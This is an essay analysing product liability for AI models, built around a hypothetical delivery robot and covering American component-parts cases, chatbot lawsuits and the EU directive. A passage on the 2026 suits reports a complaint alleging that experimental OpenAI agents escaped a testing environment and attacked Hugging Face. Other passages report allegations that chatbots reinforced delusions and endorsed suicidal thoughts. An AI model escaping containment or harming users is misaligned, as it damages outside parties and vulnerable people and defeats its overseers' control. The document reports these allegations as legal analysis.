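Fischer thinks suppliers should rarely be liable. He approves of the decisions that cleared the maker of Teflon of liability for medical implants made with it, and Congress has since protected suppliers of this kind by statute. But he notes that courts do hold a supplier liable when it builds a part to the customer's design and actually knows the design is excessively dangerous. Such a supplier doesn't have to investigate the design to find the danger, since it already knows.

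### Warnings about somebody else's part

A supplier that cannot fit a guard can often still warn. Cases are hard when the danger comes from something someone else adds later. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), manufacturers had sold pumps, blowers and turbines to the Navy. Much of the equipment arrived as "bare metal," without the asbestos insulation or parts it needed to work as intended, and the Navy added those later. Two veterans developed cancer and died. The asbestos makers had gone bankrupt, and the families apparently believed that the Navy was immune, so they sued the equipment makers for failing to warn.

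Lower courts had split three ways. Some held a manufacturer responsible whenever it could foresee that its product would be combined dangerously with another part. Others held that it never had to warn about a part it had not made, sold or installed. The Supreme Court, by six votes to three, adopted the third position, which lies between these two. A manufacturer must warn if its product requires the added part, if it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and if it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. A product "requires" a part if, for instance, the manufacturer tells the buyer to add it or the product would be useless without it.

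Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought that the firm that makes a dangerous thing is best placed to warn about it, and that spreading the duty to other firms weakens its incentive to do so. He also asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat. That example seems unfair to the majority, since a bun can be used without a hot dog. His other questions are better, because it is not obvious when a part is required rather than just the best option, or how much a manufacturer must spend on learning about other firms' products.

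The majority limited its rule to maritime law, which has traditionally taken special care of sailors, so state courts are free to ignore it on land. Wright (2021), a defence lawyer writing for a business-side legal group, lists California, Georgia and Washington among the states that reject such liability. The Tennessee Supreme Court also rejected it in *Coffman v. Armstrong International, Inc* (2021), another asbestos case. It held that, under the state's product liability statute, a court assesses a product as it was when it left the maker's control, and this equipment did not then contain the asbestos at issue.

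The Tennessee Supreme Court has since made clear that this does not bar every claim. *Woodruff v. Ford Motor Company* (July 2026) concerned a six-year-old boy who was badly injured in a crash while sitting in a booster seat. The seat's manual told parents whose seat belt was too short to ask their dealer for an extender. The boy's father had bought an extender on eBay that Ford had intended for very large adults. The court held that its asbestos ruling did not automatically defeat the claim against the seat's maker, and sent the case back without deciding whether the maker had breached a duty to warn.

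In all these cases a combination of products did the harm. If the supplied item itself injures someone, the component-parts doctrine may not apply. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc* (2016), a foundry worker, Flavio Ramos, blamed his lung disease on fumes from molten metal and dust from the plaster, sand and limestone used in moulds. The California Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to protect the suppliers, because his complaint alleged that the materials themselves, not a finished product, had injured him while he was using them as the suppliers intended. The ruling was narrow and came before any trial, and Ramos still had to prove a defect or a failure to warn.

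### The delivery robot again

The woman with the broken hip could use section 5 against the provider of the navigation model only if a court treated the model as a product. Whether a model counts as a product is still unsettled, though a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot app go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

If her claim gets that far, her best argument is that the model itself was defective. Komatsu's press worked as intended when it came down, because somebody had started it. A navigation model that steers into a pedestrian is not obviously working as intended, and section 5 protects the supplier only if the part is sound. European law also holds the maker of a defective component liable. The provider would reply that it sold the model for use behind a guard, and that needing a guard does not make a model defective if it is adequate with one.

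If the model counts as sound, she has to show participation, and the result depends on how closely the two firms worked together:

| What the provider did | Nearest comparison | Substantial participation? |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the same model to every customer | The lumber supplier | Almost certainly not |
| Answered questions about the model's response time | Technical advice in comment e | Not by itself |
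| Adapted the model to work with this robot's guard | Komatsu's wiring | A jury could find it |
| Helped choose the sensors and write the guard's two rules | Joint design work in comment e | Very probably |

Even in the last two rows, she must show that fitting this model made the robot defective. The provider would say that the guard would have lacked a rule about sharp turns with any model. She could answer that a guard that checks only the space ahead might be good enough for a model that turns slowly, and that the danger came from pairing it with one that turns quickly. Her argument would be stronger if the facts were closer to those in Memphis. Suppose the model came with its own routine for stopping when somebody was beside the robot, but the integrator's cargo lid blocked the side camera, so the routine had to stay off. If an engineer from the provider had helped connect the two systems,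 the provider might have been in Komatsu's position.

On the missing turn limit, the *Verge* factors mostly favour the provider. The ASTM standard makes the firm that designs the guarded system responsible for building the guard, which is some evidence of custom. The integrator also knows the robot's width, weight and brakes. If the same model also steers lawnmowers and warehouse trucks, no single limit would suit them all. The provider is weakest on expertise, because it may know much more than the integrator about when the model swerves.

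*Bexiga* would help her if the provider could have built in an adjustable limit that worked on any machine, like the two buttons on the press. But that case concerned a finished, ready-to-use product, and a model with no motors or wheels is hardly that. The integrator's robot fits the description better, so the integrator could not excuse a missing side sensor by saying that it expected the delivery company to add one. Under Indiana's rule, a provider whose model had no use except in pavement robots would want a dated record that it had offered a turn limiter and the integrator had declined it.

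If the provider knew that its model swerved near people, the ordinary duty to warn about one's own product would apply. *DeVries* would matter if the danger lay in another firm's part. For example, the model might work only with one make of depth sensor, which the provider does not sell and which cannot detect glass. On a ship, where *DeVries* applies, the provider would probably have to warn about the sensor unless it had reason to think that users already knew. On a pavement in Tennessee it might not have to, although a manual that told customers to buy that sensor would weaken its position after *Woodruff*.

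Fischer discusses a Georgia case about an air valve that could set off a machine after the operator had switched it off. The court let a jury decide whether the valve's maker should have warned the machine's builder, which could then have made the machine safe. The case suggests a sensible division of work for AI models, in which the provider finds out how its model fails and tells the integrator, and the integrator builds a guard that deals with those failures. A provider that kept quiet about the swerving would have a poor claim to the protection that section 5 gives to suppliers.

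*Ramos* would do little to help the woman's claim, because a finished robot hit her. It might help a technician who was injured when the model moved a test rig in the integrator's workshop, before the robot was finished. Even the technician's argument would be weak, because a model can injure someone only by moving a machine, while limestone dust can do so directly.

None of these rules gives a certificate any special effect on whom she can sue. The certificate could still be evidence, much as the sales contract was in *D'Angelo*. A provider arguing that the integrator should have added the missing rule would want the jury to see the file the integrator gave the certifier. That file could hurt the provider's case if it showed that the provider's own engineers had helped write it.

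## When is an AI model defective, and when is the guard?

The component-parts doctrine protects a model provider only if its model was not defective. A court considers whether the model was defective only if it treats the model as a product.

For decades American courts treated software as a service and resolved disputes under the user agreement, as McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*. Social media cases have unsettled this approach. In March 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product. Later that year a federal judge there held that some social media platform features resembled tangible property closely enough to support product liability claims.

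If a court treats the model as a service, an injured person has to prove negligence. In such cases, a profession such as medicine often sets the standard of care, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. People who train navigation models don't belong to a licensed profession, so a court would have to work out their standard with little guidance.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal judge in Florida faced the question in a lawsuit over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. He had used Character.AI, an app for talking with AI-generated characters, for less than a year. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024, alleging that he became addicted to the app and that it led to his death.

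The defendants argued that the app was a service, but on 21 May 2025 the judge held that it was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas or expressions in its conversations. *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) lists the design faults that Garcia alleged: the characters imitated human mannerisms, and the app did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content or report problems. The judge reasoned that the conversations may have done the harm, but that the alleged faults made those conversations possible.

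Google had not sold the app, so Garcia sued it as the maker of a component. Her allegations closely follow the wording of section 5 on substantial participation:

- Google's staff invented and first built the model underlying the app.
- Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design.
- Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.
- Google gave Character Technologies access to its cloud infrastructure.
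- Integrating the model made the app defective and caused the boy's death.

Google replied that Garcia had not identified any Google component in the app or any role Google played in integrating one. The judge let the claim go ahead, and also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped distribute a defective product. In 2021, before the app's founders left Google, employees there had worried that users would read too much meaning into a language model's words, and Google had decided not to launch the model.

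None of this was a finding of fact, because at that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other courts, and in July 2025 the judge refused to certify this one for an early appeal. Google said it strongly disagreed and had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

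*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, seems to overstate the risk that any firm offering a language model for integration could now be strictly liable for whatever its customers build. Garcia alleged much more than a sale, and the judge noted that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. The post objects more persuasively to the distinction between an app and the ideas in it, since nobody can describe a fault in the app without describing what the app does. This objection matters less for a delivery robot, because a steering command expresses no idea and a firm is unlikely to claim free-speech protection for a command that turns the robot into a pedestrian's path.

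The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle the case before trial, and the court dismissed it, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the two companies also agreed "in principle" to settle several similar suits. No court decided whether Google had supplied a component, or whether that component was defective.

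### The suits of 2026

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs say that the chatbot reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) calls them the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". McWaters and Stubblefield take the title as a sign that courts are willing to embrace product claims against AI companies. The title is weak evidence of that, since a court can group cases by what the plaintiffs allege without accepting the allegations. In *Raine*, one of the suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation when Mondaq published *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. OpenAI both trains the model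 and sells the chatbot, so these cases could settle whether a chatbot is a product without settling what a separate model provider owes.

In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, a verdict that is also easy to misread as a product liability ruling. Epstein Becker Green describes the jury as applying product liability logic to the design of algorithms, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* treats it as still undecided whether California's product liability law covers platform features. Google must defend a suit over false statements by its AI, as Claims Journal reported in *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), but that claim is for defamation.

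In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer says that ChatGPT helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, producing more than 60 court filings. The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abetting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. None of these is a product liability claim, but the arguments bear on one, as Kalish (2026) shows in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is a tool and cannot have the knowledge or intent the claims require. The insurer answered that product liability makes a toolmaker responsible for its tool. So a provider that calls its model a mere tool may defeat claims that depend on intent but strengthen a claim that the model is defective. The case was still pending in October 2026.

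California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards it puts on its public models. The state sued for public nuisance and unfair competition, not for a design defect, though a missing safeguard sounds like one. OpenAI had not sold the experimental models to anyone, and Ramakrishnan points out that product liability does not cover harm from models a firm uses only internally, or from many that developers release openly. If the delivery robot's integrator had downloaded a free model, the woman might have no product claim against the firm that trained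 it, even in a state that treats models as products.

### What is a defect when everybody expects errors?

Suppose she gets past this obstacle. The provider sold its navigation model with a data sheet that gives its error rate near pedestrians as one unsafe turn in 10,000 km. The integrator added a guard partly because the provider never promised that the model would be perfect. When the model steered towards the woman, it made the kind of error that the provider had disclosed.

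She could hardly call this a manufacturing defect, because every copy of the model contains the same numbers. She would have to attack the design or the warnings, and *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) asks how anyone can prove a defect in a "black box" of billions or trillions of inscrutable numbers. She may not need to interpret them. Her expert could feed the robot's recorded sensor data to a rival model, or to another version of the same one, and see whether it makes the same turn. One better turn would prove little, because the other model may fail somewhere else, so the expert would have to compare error rates over many recorded situations.

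Courts can use that comparison in the usual test for a design defect, which is whether a safer and feasible design existed. Suppose a model used in robots near pedestrians proposes 2,000 unsafe turns a year. Guards stop 99% of them, and the rest injure 20 people, with an average loss of $30,000 each. Retraining the model would cost $300,000 a year and cut its unsafe turns by three quarters. That would prevent 15 injuries, worth $450,000, so a court that weighs risks against costs would probably find the existing model defective. If the guards stopped 99.9% of the unsafe turns, only two people would be hurt. Retraining would then prevent $45,000 in losses for the same $300,000, and the model would pass the test.

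Whether a model is defective "in itself" may therefore depend on the guard in front of it. If the court leaves guards out of the calculation, retraining counts as preventing 1,500 injuries worth $45 million, and the provider has almost no defence. The better approach is probably to look at how the provider sold the model. A provider can fairly ask a court to count the guard if it refuses to supply anyone without a suitable one, but not if it sells to any customer who pays.

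The woman could also argue that the provider hid or understated failures it knew about. If the provider's own tests had found an unsafe turn every 1,000 km, the data sheet's figure would be a defective warning even if nobody could have built a better model. She would still have to show that the truth would have changed what someone did, for example that the integrator would have added a limit on sharp turns. In *Garcia*, the mother met this requirement at the pleading stage by alleging that she would have kept her son off the app.

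This test gives providers a reason not to look for failures, since they can't hide what they haven't found. It helps that suppliers must warn of dangers they should have known about as well as those they knew, but proving what a firm should have found is harder than using its emails to show what it knew. In 2025, a judge treated a concern that Google employees had raised in 2021 as possible evidence of guilty knowledge. Ramakrishnan finds it especially disturbing that liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since society relies on them to find those risks.

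A model could also count as defective because it fell short of its documentation. This test has the advantage that a shortfall can be measured. If the delivery company's forty robots together cover 1,000 km a day near pedestrians, the data sheet implies about three unsafe turns in 30 days. Suppose the guards log ten. At the promised rate, the chance of ten or more is about one in 900, provided that the errors are independent and none of the ten is a false alarm. A single unsafe turn, like the one that hurt the woman, is consistent with both the promised rate and the higher one.

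Documentation is a poor way to define a defect, though. A provider could avoid a finding of defect by promising very little, and even a dangerous model would pass if its data sheet admitted the danger. Documentation works better as evidence, perhaps best for the integrator, which read the data sheet and designed the guard around it. The woman never saw the data sheet, but she expected a robot on the pavement not to run into her, and some courts ask what ordinary consumers expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how the plaintiffs in *Raine* plead their case against ChatGPT partly in those terms. This test suits a finished robot better than the model inside it, because the model's only consumer is another company.

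### Dividing fault along the chain

Beatriz Botero Arcila draws on the law of component suppliers in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) to suggest what courts should consider when several firms contributed to an AI system:

- the relative expertise of the firms
- the stage of the AI's life at which safety measures would be most efficient
- the context in which somebody deployed the system
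- whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use and risk
- how far each firm participated in the outcome that caused the harm

The first two resemble the *Verge* factors, but Botero Arcila also separates programming, fine-tuning and implementation, which different firms may do. If a third company had fine-tuned a general navigation model on recordings of city pavements, it might be the one that could most cheaply have trained the model not to swerve. Foreseeability would count against whoever sold the model for pavement use, since that firm could hardly claim that it did not expect pedestrians. By contrast, OpenAI told a Florida court that it had no way of knowing what a mass shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

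The factors have no set weights, and in the robot's case they support different conclusions. They would be more useful for dividing a loss among firms than for predicting who must pay. Botero Arcila's report for Mozilla proposes a similar approach, in which firms along the chain would share liability where a claimant can show fault. The law would ease or reverse the burden of proof and give claimants better access to evidence. Some cases would still need stricter rules.

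Ramakrishnan would also base liability on fault, by developing the law of negligence. A foundation model can serve as a chatbot, a tool or an agent, and firms can sell it, release it openly or keep it in-house. The duty to take reasonable care covers all of these cases, as well as the careless supply of a dangerous model that has no defect. It also lets a court consider a model's benefits to people other than its buyers, which stricter liability may suppress. Product liability focuses more narrowly on finished products and consumers' interests, and the woman on the pavement was not a consumer.

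The drawback is that she would need evidence of what the provider's engineers did wrong. Ramakrishnan's answer is a malfunction rule within negligence law. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the injured person could take the case to a jury with no other evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. The rule would help many victims of chatbots, because a chatbot's worst statements are clearly flawed behaviour. It is harder to apply to a guarded model. The provider would argue that one bad proposal in 10,000 km is expected of a component sold for use behind a guard, and that the machine as a whole malfunctioned only when the guard let the proposal through.

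### Could adding a guard increase its maker's liability?

Under that reply, the woman's claim would be against the integrator, and an argument in recent tort scholarship would make the integrator's position much worse. The argument starts from the 1998 Restatement, which treats a malfunction like a manufacturing defect, as a departure from what the maker evidently intended.

Comparing a product's behaviour with what its maker intended works well for an airbag. The maker intends it to inflate when sensors register certain physical triggers, so if it inflates on cue and the passenger is still hurt, it has worked as intended. But developers often define AI safety measures by goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The intended behaviour is then the safe outcome itself, so every harm the measure should have prevented is a departure from it. The maker becomes strictly liable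 for all of those harms, while a maker that added no such measure is judged only on whether its design was reasonable.

The proposed remedy goes back to the American Law Institute's 1965 summary. On this reading, the original rule was a kind of warranty against malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations, and no contract could disclaim it. A court would ask whether the guard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. An injury alone would not prove a malfunction, because adequately warned consumers do not expect a guard to remove every risk.

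The three standards give different answers for the ways in which harm can get past a guard:

| What went wrong | Judged by the written rules | Judged by the goal "do not hurt anyone" | Judged by informed expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule covered the sharp turn | No malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction, unless the maker disclosed the gap |
| The floor was wet | No malfunction | Malfunction | No malfunction if the manual said dry floors only |
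| A programmer left out the braking delay | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Emergency braking threw the load onto a worker | No malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction, unless the maker warned of it |
| The operator loosened the setting | No malfunction | Doubtful, since the guard worked when sold | No malfunction |

The standards fully agree only on coding errors, and strict liability for those should be uncontroversial. For other failures, the result depends mostly on whether a court looks at the guard's rules or at the goal behind them. A guard that limits speed and stopping distance is much more like an airbag than like a filter for harmful content. Its specification states what the maker intended, and the assumptions in its certificate state the limits of that intention. The argument for liability is therefore strongest against learned filters and weakest against fixed guards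 that certifiers can examine. The maker of a fixed guard could still lose this advantage if its brochure promised that the robot would never hit anyone.

The remedy does not always help the maker. Airbus's filter on Qantas Flight 72 followed its algorithm, so it did not malfunction by its written rules. But passengers do not expect an airliner to dive because one sensor sent false spikes, and no one had warned them that it might. The remedy also works poorly for bystanders. If the delivery company's informed expectations count, a manual the woman never saw could defeat her claim. If her own expectations count, the maker again pays for nearly every injury, because no warning reached her.

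Even if courts accepted the malfunction argument in full, it would rarely pay to leave a guard out. Let *b* be the share of injuries that the guard prevents, and *p* the share of injuries for which the maker would have to pay if it sold the machine with no guard. If the maker must pay for every injury that gets past the guard, and the average injury costs the same either way, adding the guard raises its total bill only when:

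1 − *b* > *p*

The rule would mainly discourage weak guards, including some that are cheap and worth having. It would discourage a guard that prevents 99% of injuries only if fewer than 1% of injuries without the guard led to a payment. That is hard to believe, because a missing guard is itself a classic design defect, as the maker of John Bexiga's punch press found. For a guard that prevents only 30% of injuries, fewer than 70% would have to lead to a payment, which is quite likely.

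The extra liability would fall on whoever made the guard, which in the robot's case is the integrator. A provider that built its own stopping routine into the model would take on the same risk, while a provider that sold the model alone and told customers to add a guard would avoid it. Courts that accepted the argument would therefore give providers a reason to leave safety measures to others.

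## How does European law divide liability between model provider and integrator?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product, while American courts are still arguing about whether it is one. Under the directive's preamble, courts should treat software developers as manufacturers, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that this includes developers of AI systems.

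The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old law covered only products from before that day, so a robot delivered on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026. The date applies to each robot separately. If the delivery company received twenty of its forty robots in November 2026 and the rest in January 2027, the old law would cover the first twenty and the new directive would cover the others.

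### Two manufacturers of one robot

Article 8(1) makes the integrator liable as the manufacturer of a defective robot, even if the defect came from a component it bought. The model provider is also liable if its defective model made the robot defective and the integration was within the robot manufacturer's control.

Under article 4(5), the robot's manufacturer has "control" if it carried out the integration or merely agreed to it. An integrator that buys a model and builds it in has plainly done so.

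Suppose the provider runs the model on its own servers and replaces it with a version that turns more sharply. Under this definition, the update is within the integrator's control if the integrator had agreed to automatic updates, even though it never tested the new version. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11(2) removes that defence where the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. ASTM aims to let an integrator upgrade a model with little further approval, but in Europe the integrator would be responsible for every upgrade.

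If the provider is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are liable too. An integrator in Munich that brought in a Californian model may well be the importer. The woman with the broken hip could then sue the integrator in Germany, and the integrator would have to pursue the provider in California.

### Is a model behind an interface a component?

Many providers don't give customers a copy of their model. Instead, the customer's machine sends data over the internet through an application programming interface (API) and receives the model's answer. The provider might argue that it sells a service and that nothing of its own is inside the robot.

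That argument will probably fail. Article 4(4) defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", or any related service that someone integrates into a product or connects with it. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. If a robot cannot steer without the provider's server, the service running on that server fits this definition almost exactly.

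The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill the German federal government sent to parliament in February, gives a similar example in its explanatory notes. An autonomous car crashes because its navigation service suddenly fails. If the carmaker had agreed to the connection, both the carmaker and the navigation provider are liable. The notes also treat software as a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud.

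A provider could argue more narrowly that the preamble mentions AI systems and that a bare model is only one part of a system. It would still have to explain why a model is not an "intangible item". According to the German notes, neither the directive nor the bill defines software, which leaves both open to new technology.

The exclusion of information has more substance. The preamble says that information is not a product, and the German notes give the contents of e-books and bare source code as examples. Wagner's expert opinion for the Bundestag's legal committee, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), applies this to chatbots. In the *Krone* case, under the old directive, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. Wagner thinks the result would be the same today if a chatbot gave the advice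 and somebody fell ill.

A steering command is different because it goes to a motor and nobody reads it. So a provider of a general-purpose model could be strictly liable when one customer uses the model to steer robots, but not when another uses it to answer questions about medicines. Wagner defends the exclusion, arguing that a product-safety test is badly suited to weighing freedom of expression against other rights. The exclusion's boundary will be hard to draw if a robot's model advises a human operator, who then presses the button.

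A provider also falls outside the directive if its model is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity (Article 2(2)). According to the German notes, non-profit organisations generally qualify. A company that releases a model to attract customers for its paid hosting would find it harder to qualify, since supply can be commercial even if it is free of charge. Where the exemption applies, the integrator is liable for the model's defects, and the woman cannot claim against the provider under the directive.

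### What she has to prove

Under article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The article has no separate categories for manufacture, design and warning defects, and the woman doesn't have to propose a better design. Because it refers to what a person may expect, it should not matter much that she never saw the robot's manual.

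A court has to consider all the circumstances, and article 7(2) lists several that bear on guarded models, including the instructions, foreseeable use, and the foreseeable effect on the product of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A model provider could rely on the last of these to argue that a court should judge its model with a guard in place, at least if the provider could reasonably expect customers to add one.

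For products whose purpose is to prevent damage, the list also requires the court to consider "any failure of the product to fulfil that purpose". This description fits a safety guard as well as a smoke alarm. The rule resembles the American argument that a safety measure malfunctions whenever it fails to prevent harm, but here the failure is only one of several circumstances and is not decisive on its own.

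Liability might depend on whether the guard is sold on its own or as part of a robot. A firm that sells guards separately is selling a product meant to prevent damage, while the integrator's robot is meant to carry parcels. The woman could reply that software is a product even when it is built into another product, so the guard inside the robot has its own purpose. I think courts in different countries might disagree about this.

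The claimant must prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, article 9 requires the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over raw sensor data might not be enough.

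The duty to disclose evidence applies only to a defendant, which is a good reason to sue both firms. If she sued the integrator alone, article 9 would not give her the provider's test results. The duty also covers only evidence that exists. An integrator that never recorded what its guard did would have nothing to disclose, unless another law had required it to keep records.

The German government expected disclosure to be a very small burden on companies. It estimated that claimants would request disclosure in about 1,000 cases a year and that each request would take a company 40 minutes. In a dispute about why a learned model acted as it did, finding the right log file alone might take longer than that.

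Article 10 then lets a court presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances

If the defect is established and the injury is the kind such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes the causal link. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the woman need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

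The malfunction presumption is close to the rule Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. It should help the claimant against the integrator, since a delivery robot that drives into a pedestrian on a dry pavement has fairly obviously malfunctioned. It is weaker against the provider, because the data sheet disclosed that the model would occasionally make such a turn.

Wagner has found a contradiction in the presumption about safety requirements. Under article 7, a product that lacks the safety the law requires is defective, whereas under article 10, breaking a safety requirement only creates a presumption of defectiveness, which the manufacturer can rebut. Germany copied both rules, and Wagner thinks only the EU's Court of Justice can resolve the conflict.

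### "The fault was in your design"

Article 11(1)(f) is the European counterpart of the component-parts doctrine. A component manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the finished product's defect is "attributable to the design" of that product, or to instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the component manufacturer.

European and American law differ mainly in who has to prove what. In an American court, the woman would have to show that the provider substantially participated in the robot's design. In a European court, she must show that the model was defective and made the robot defective. The provider must then prove that the robot's design or the integrator's instructions were to blame. That would be harder to prove for a provider that helped write the guard's rules, but the woman doesn't have to prove that it helped.

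The defence is less clear when the model and the design both contributed to the defect. If "attributable" means partly attributable, almost any provider could escape liability, because someone can nearly always describe a rule that would have stopped the bad command. If it means wholly attributable, the defence adds little, because a provider whose model played no part in the robot's defect is not liable anyway.

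The defence makes most sense when the model is defective only in this setting. For example, the provider might have trained the model for golf buggies, and the integrator put it in a pavement robot without asking. Or the integrator might have told the provider to make the model turn faster because slow turns delayed deliveries. If the model is unsafe on a pavement in either case, the integrator's choice made it so. But if the model swerves near people in every machine, a missing rule in one customer's guard should not excuse the provider.

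Providers might also invoke Article 11(1)(e), which excuses a defect that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Wagner knows of no German case in 40 years in which a manufacturer succeeded with this defence. Some defects in learned models may fit the defence better, but it does not cover a tendency to swerve near pedestrians, because a long enough test would have revealed that tendency. The relevant knowledge also includes what emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product.

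### Who ends up paying

If the woman's loss is €300,000 and both firms are liable, Article 12(1) makes their liability joint and several, so she can claim the full amount from either. Under Article 13(1), a firm's liability to her is not reduced because a third party also contributed to the harm, for example a courier who overloaded the robot. A court may reduce her compensation only if she was at fault herself, for example by stepping backwards into the robot's path while filming it.

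Article 15 forbids contract terms that limit liability towards an injured person. If the provider's terms of use exclude all liability for physical injury, that exclusion does not bind the injured person.

A firm that has paid the injured person can seek recourse from the other firm under national law. Germany's bill would divide the loss according to the circumstances, especially which firm mainly caused the damage.

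Under an exception in article 12(2), the integrator has no recourse against a provider that was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market, if the integrator had waived its claim by contract. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting partner and linked companies. A start-up that outgrows these limits keeps the protection for software it had already placed on the market. The woman can still sue the provider, but if she collects from the integrator, as she probably would, the integrator bears all €300,000.

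Article 6 covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The woman could claim her medical costs and lost wages, and compensation for pain as far as national law allows. She could also claim for a laptop broken in the fall, even if she used it partly for work. Article 6 excludes a laptop used only for work, although she might recover its value in negligence.

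Wagner calls the consequences of this limit absurd. If a defective product causes a pile-up, the owner of a private car can claim under the directive, but the owner of a delivery van cannot. The delivery company could not claim under it for damage to its robots either, because only natural persons can claim. However, the new law is more generous to people with small losses because, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*, it drops the €500 that victims used to bear themselves when a product damaged their property.

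### From the directive to national law

A directive tells member states what their law must achieve, and a private person generally cannot enforce it against a company until the state has acted. The deadline is 9 December 2026. Many countries were far from ready in August, when Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27:

| Progress in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
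| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The Bundestag has since voted on Germany's new product liability law. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, gave 8 October as the date, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the law passed that month and applies from 9 December. It is the first thorough revision of German product liability law since 1989.

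The government's bill followed the directive closely but put its rules in a more usable order. Under Section 4, if a defective component makes a product defective, and the product's manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration, the manufacturers of the product and the component are both liable. Wagner approved of the new order and said critics who thought the law too hard on business should have raised their objections in Brussels.

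Austria's delay in implementing the directive means some victims might not get the new presumptions. Its draft law was out for consultation until 12 November, and on 4 December Januschewsky reported that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. If a new robot injures someone in Vienna before Austria acts, the court will have to apply the old Austrian law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

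Member states may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive unless it permits them to. Reed Smith sees possible breaches in Finland and Sweden, whose drafts use less demanding language than the directive's "excessive difficulties". This could matter a great deal for learned models, where technical difficulty is normal. Finland also excludes the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the directive permits that exclusion.

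### Article 25 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out firms' duties to regulators. Most of its duties for high-risk AI systems fall on the "provider", meaning the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For the robot, that firm is normally the integrator, so we call this role the "regulated provider" to distinguish it from the model provider.

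Article 25 decides who has the role when several firms were involved. A firm becomes the regulated provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

A manufacturer of certain regulated products also becomes the regulated provider of a high-risk AI safety component if it sells the component with the product under its own name. An integrator that sells a machine under its own brand can hardly avoid becoming the provider.

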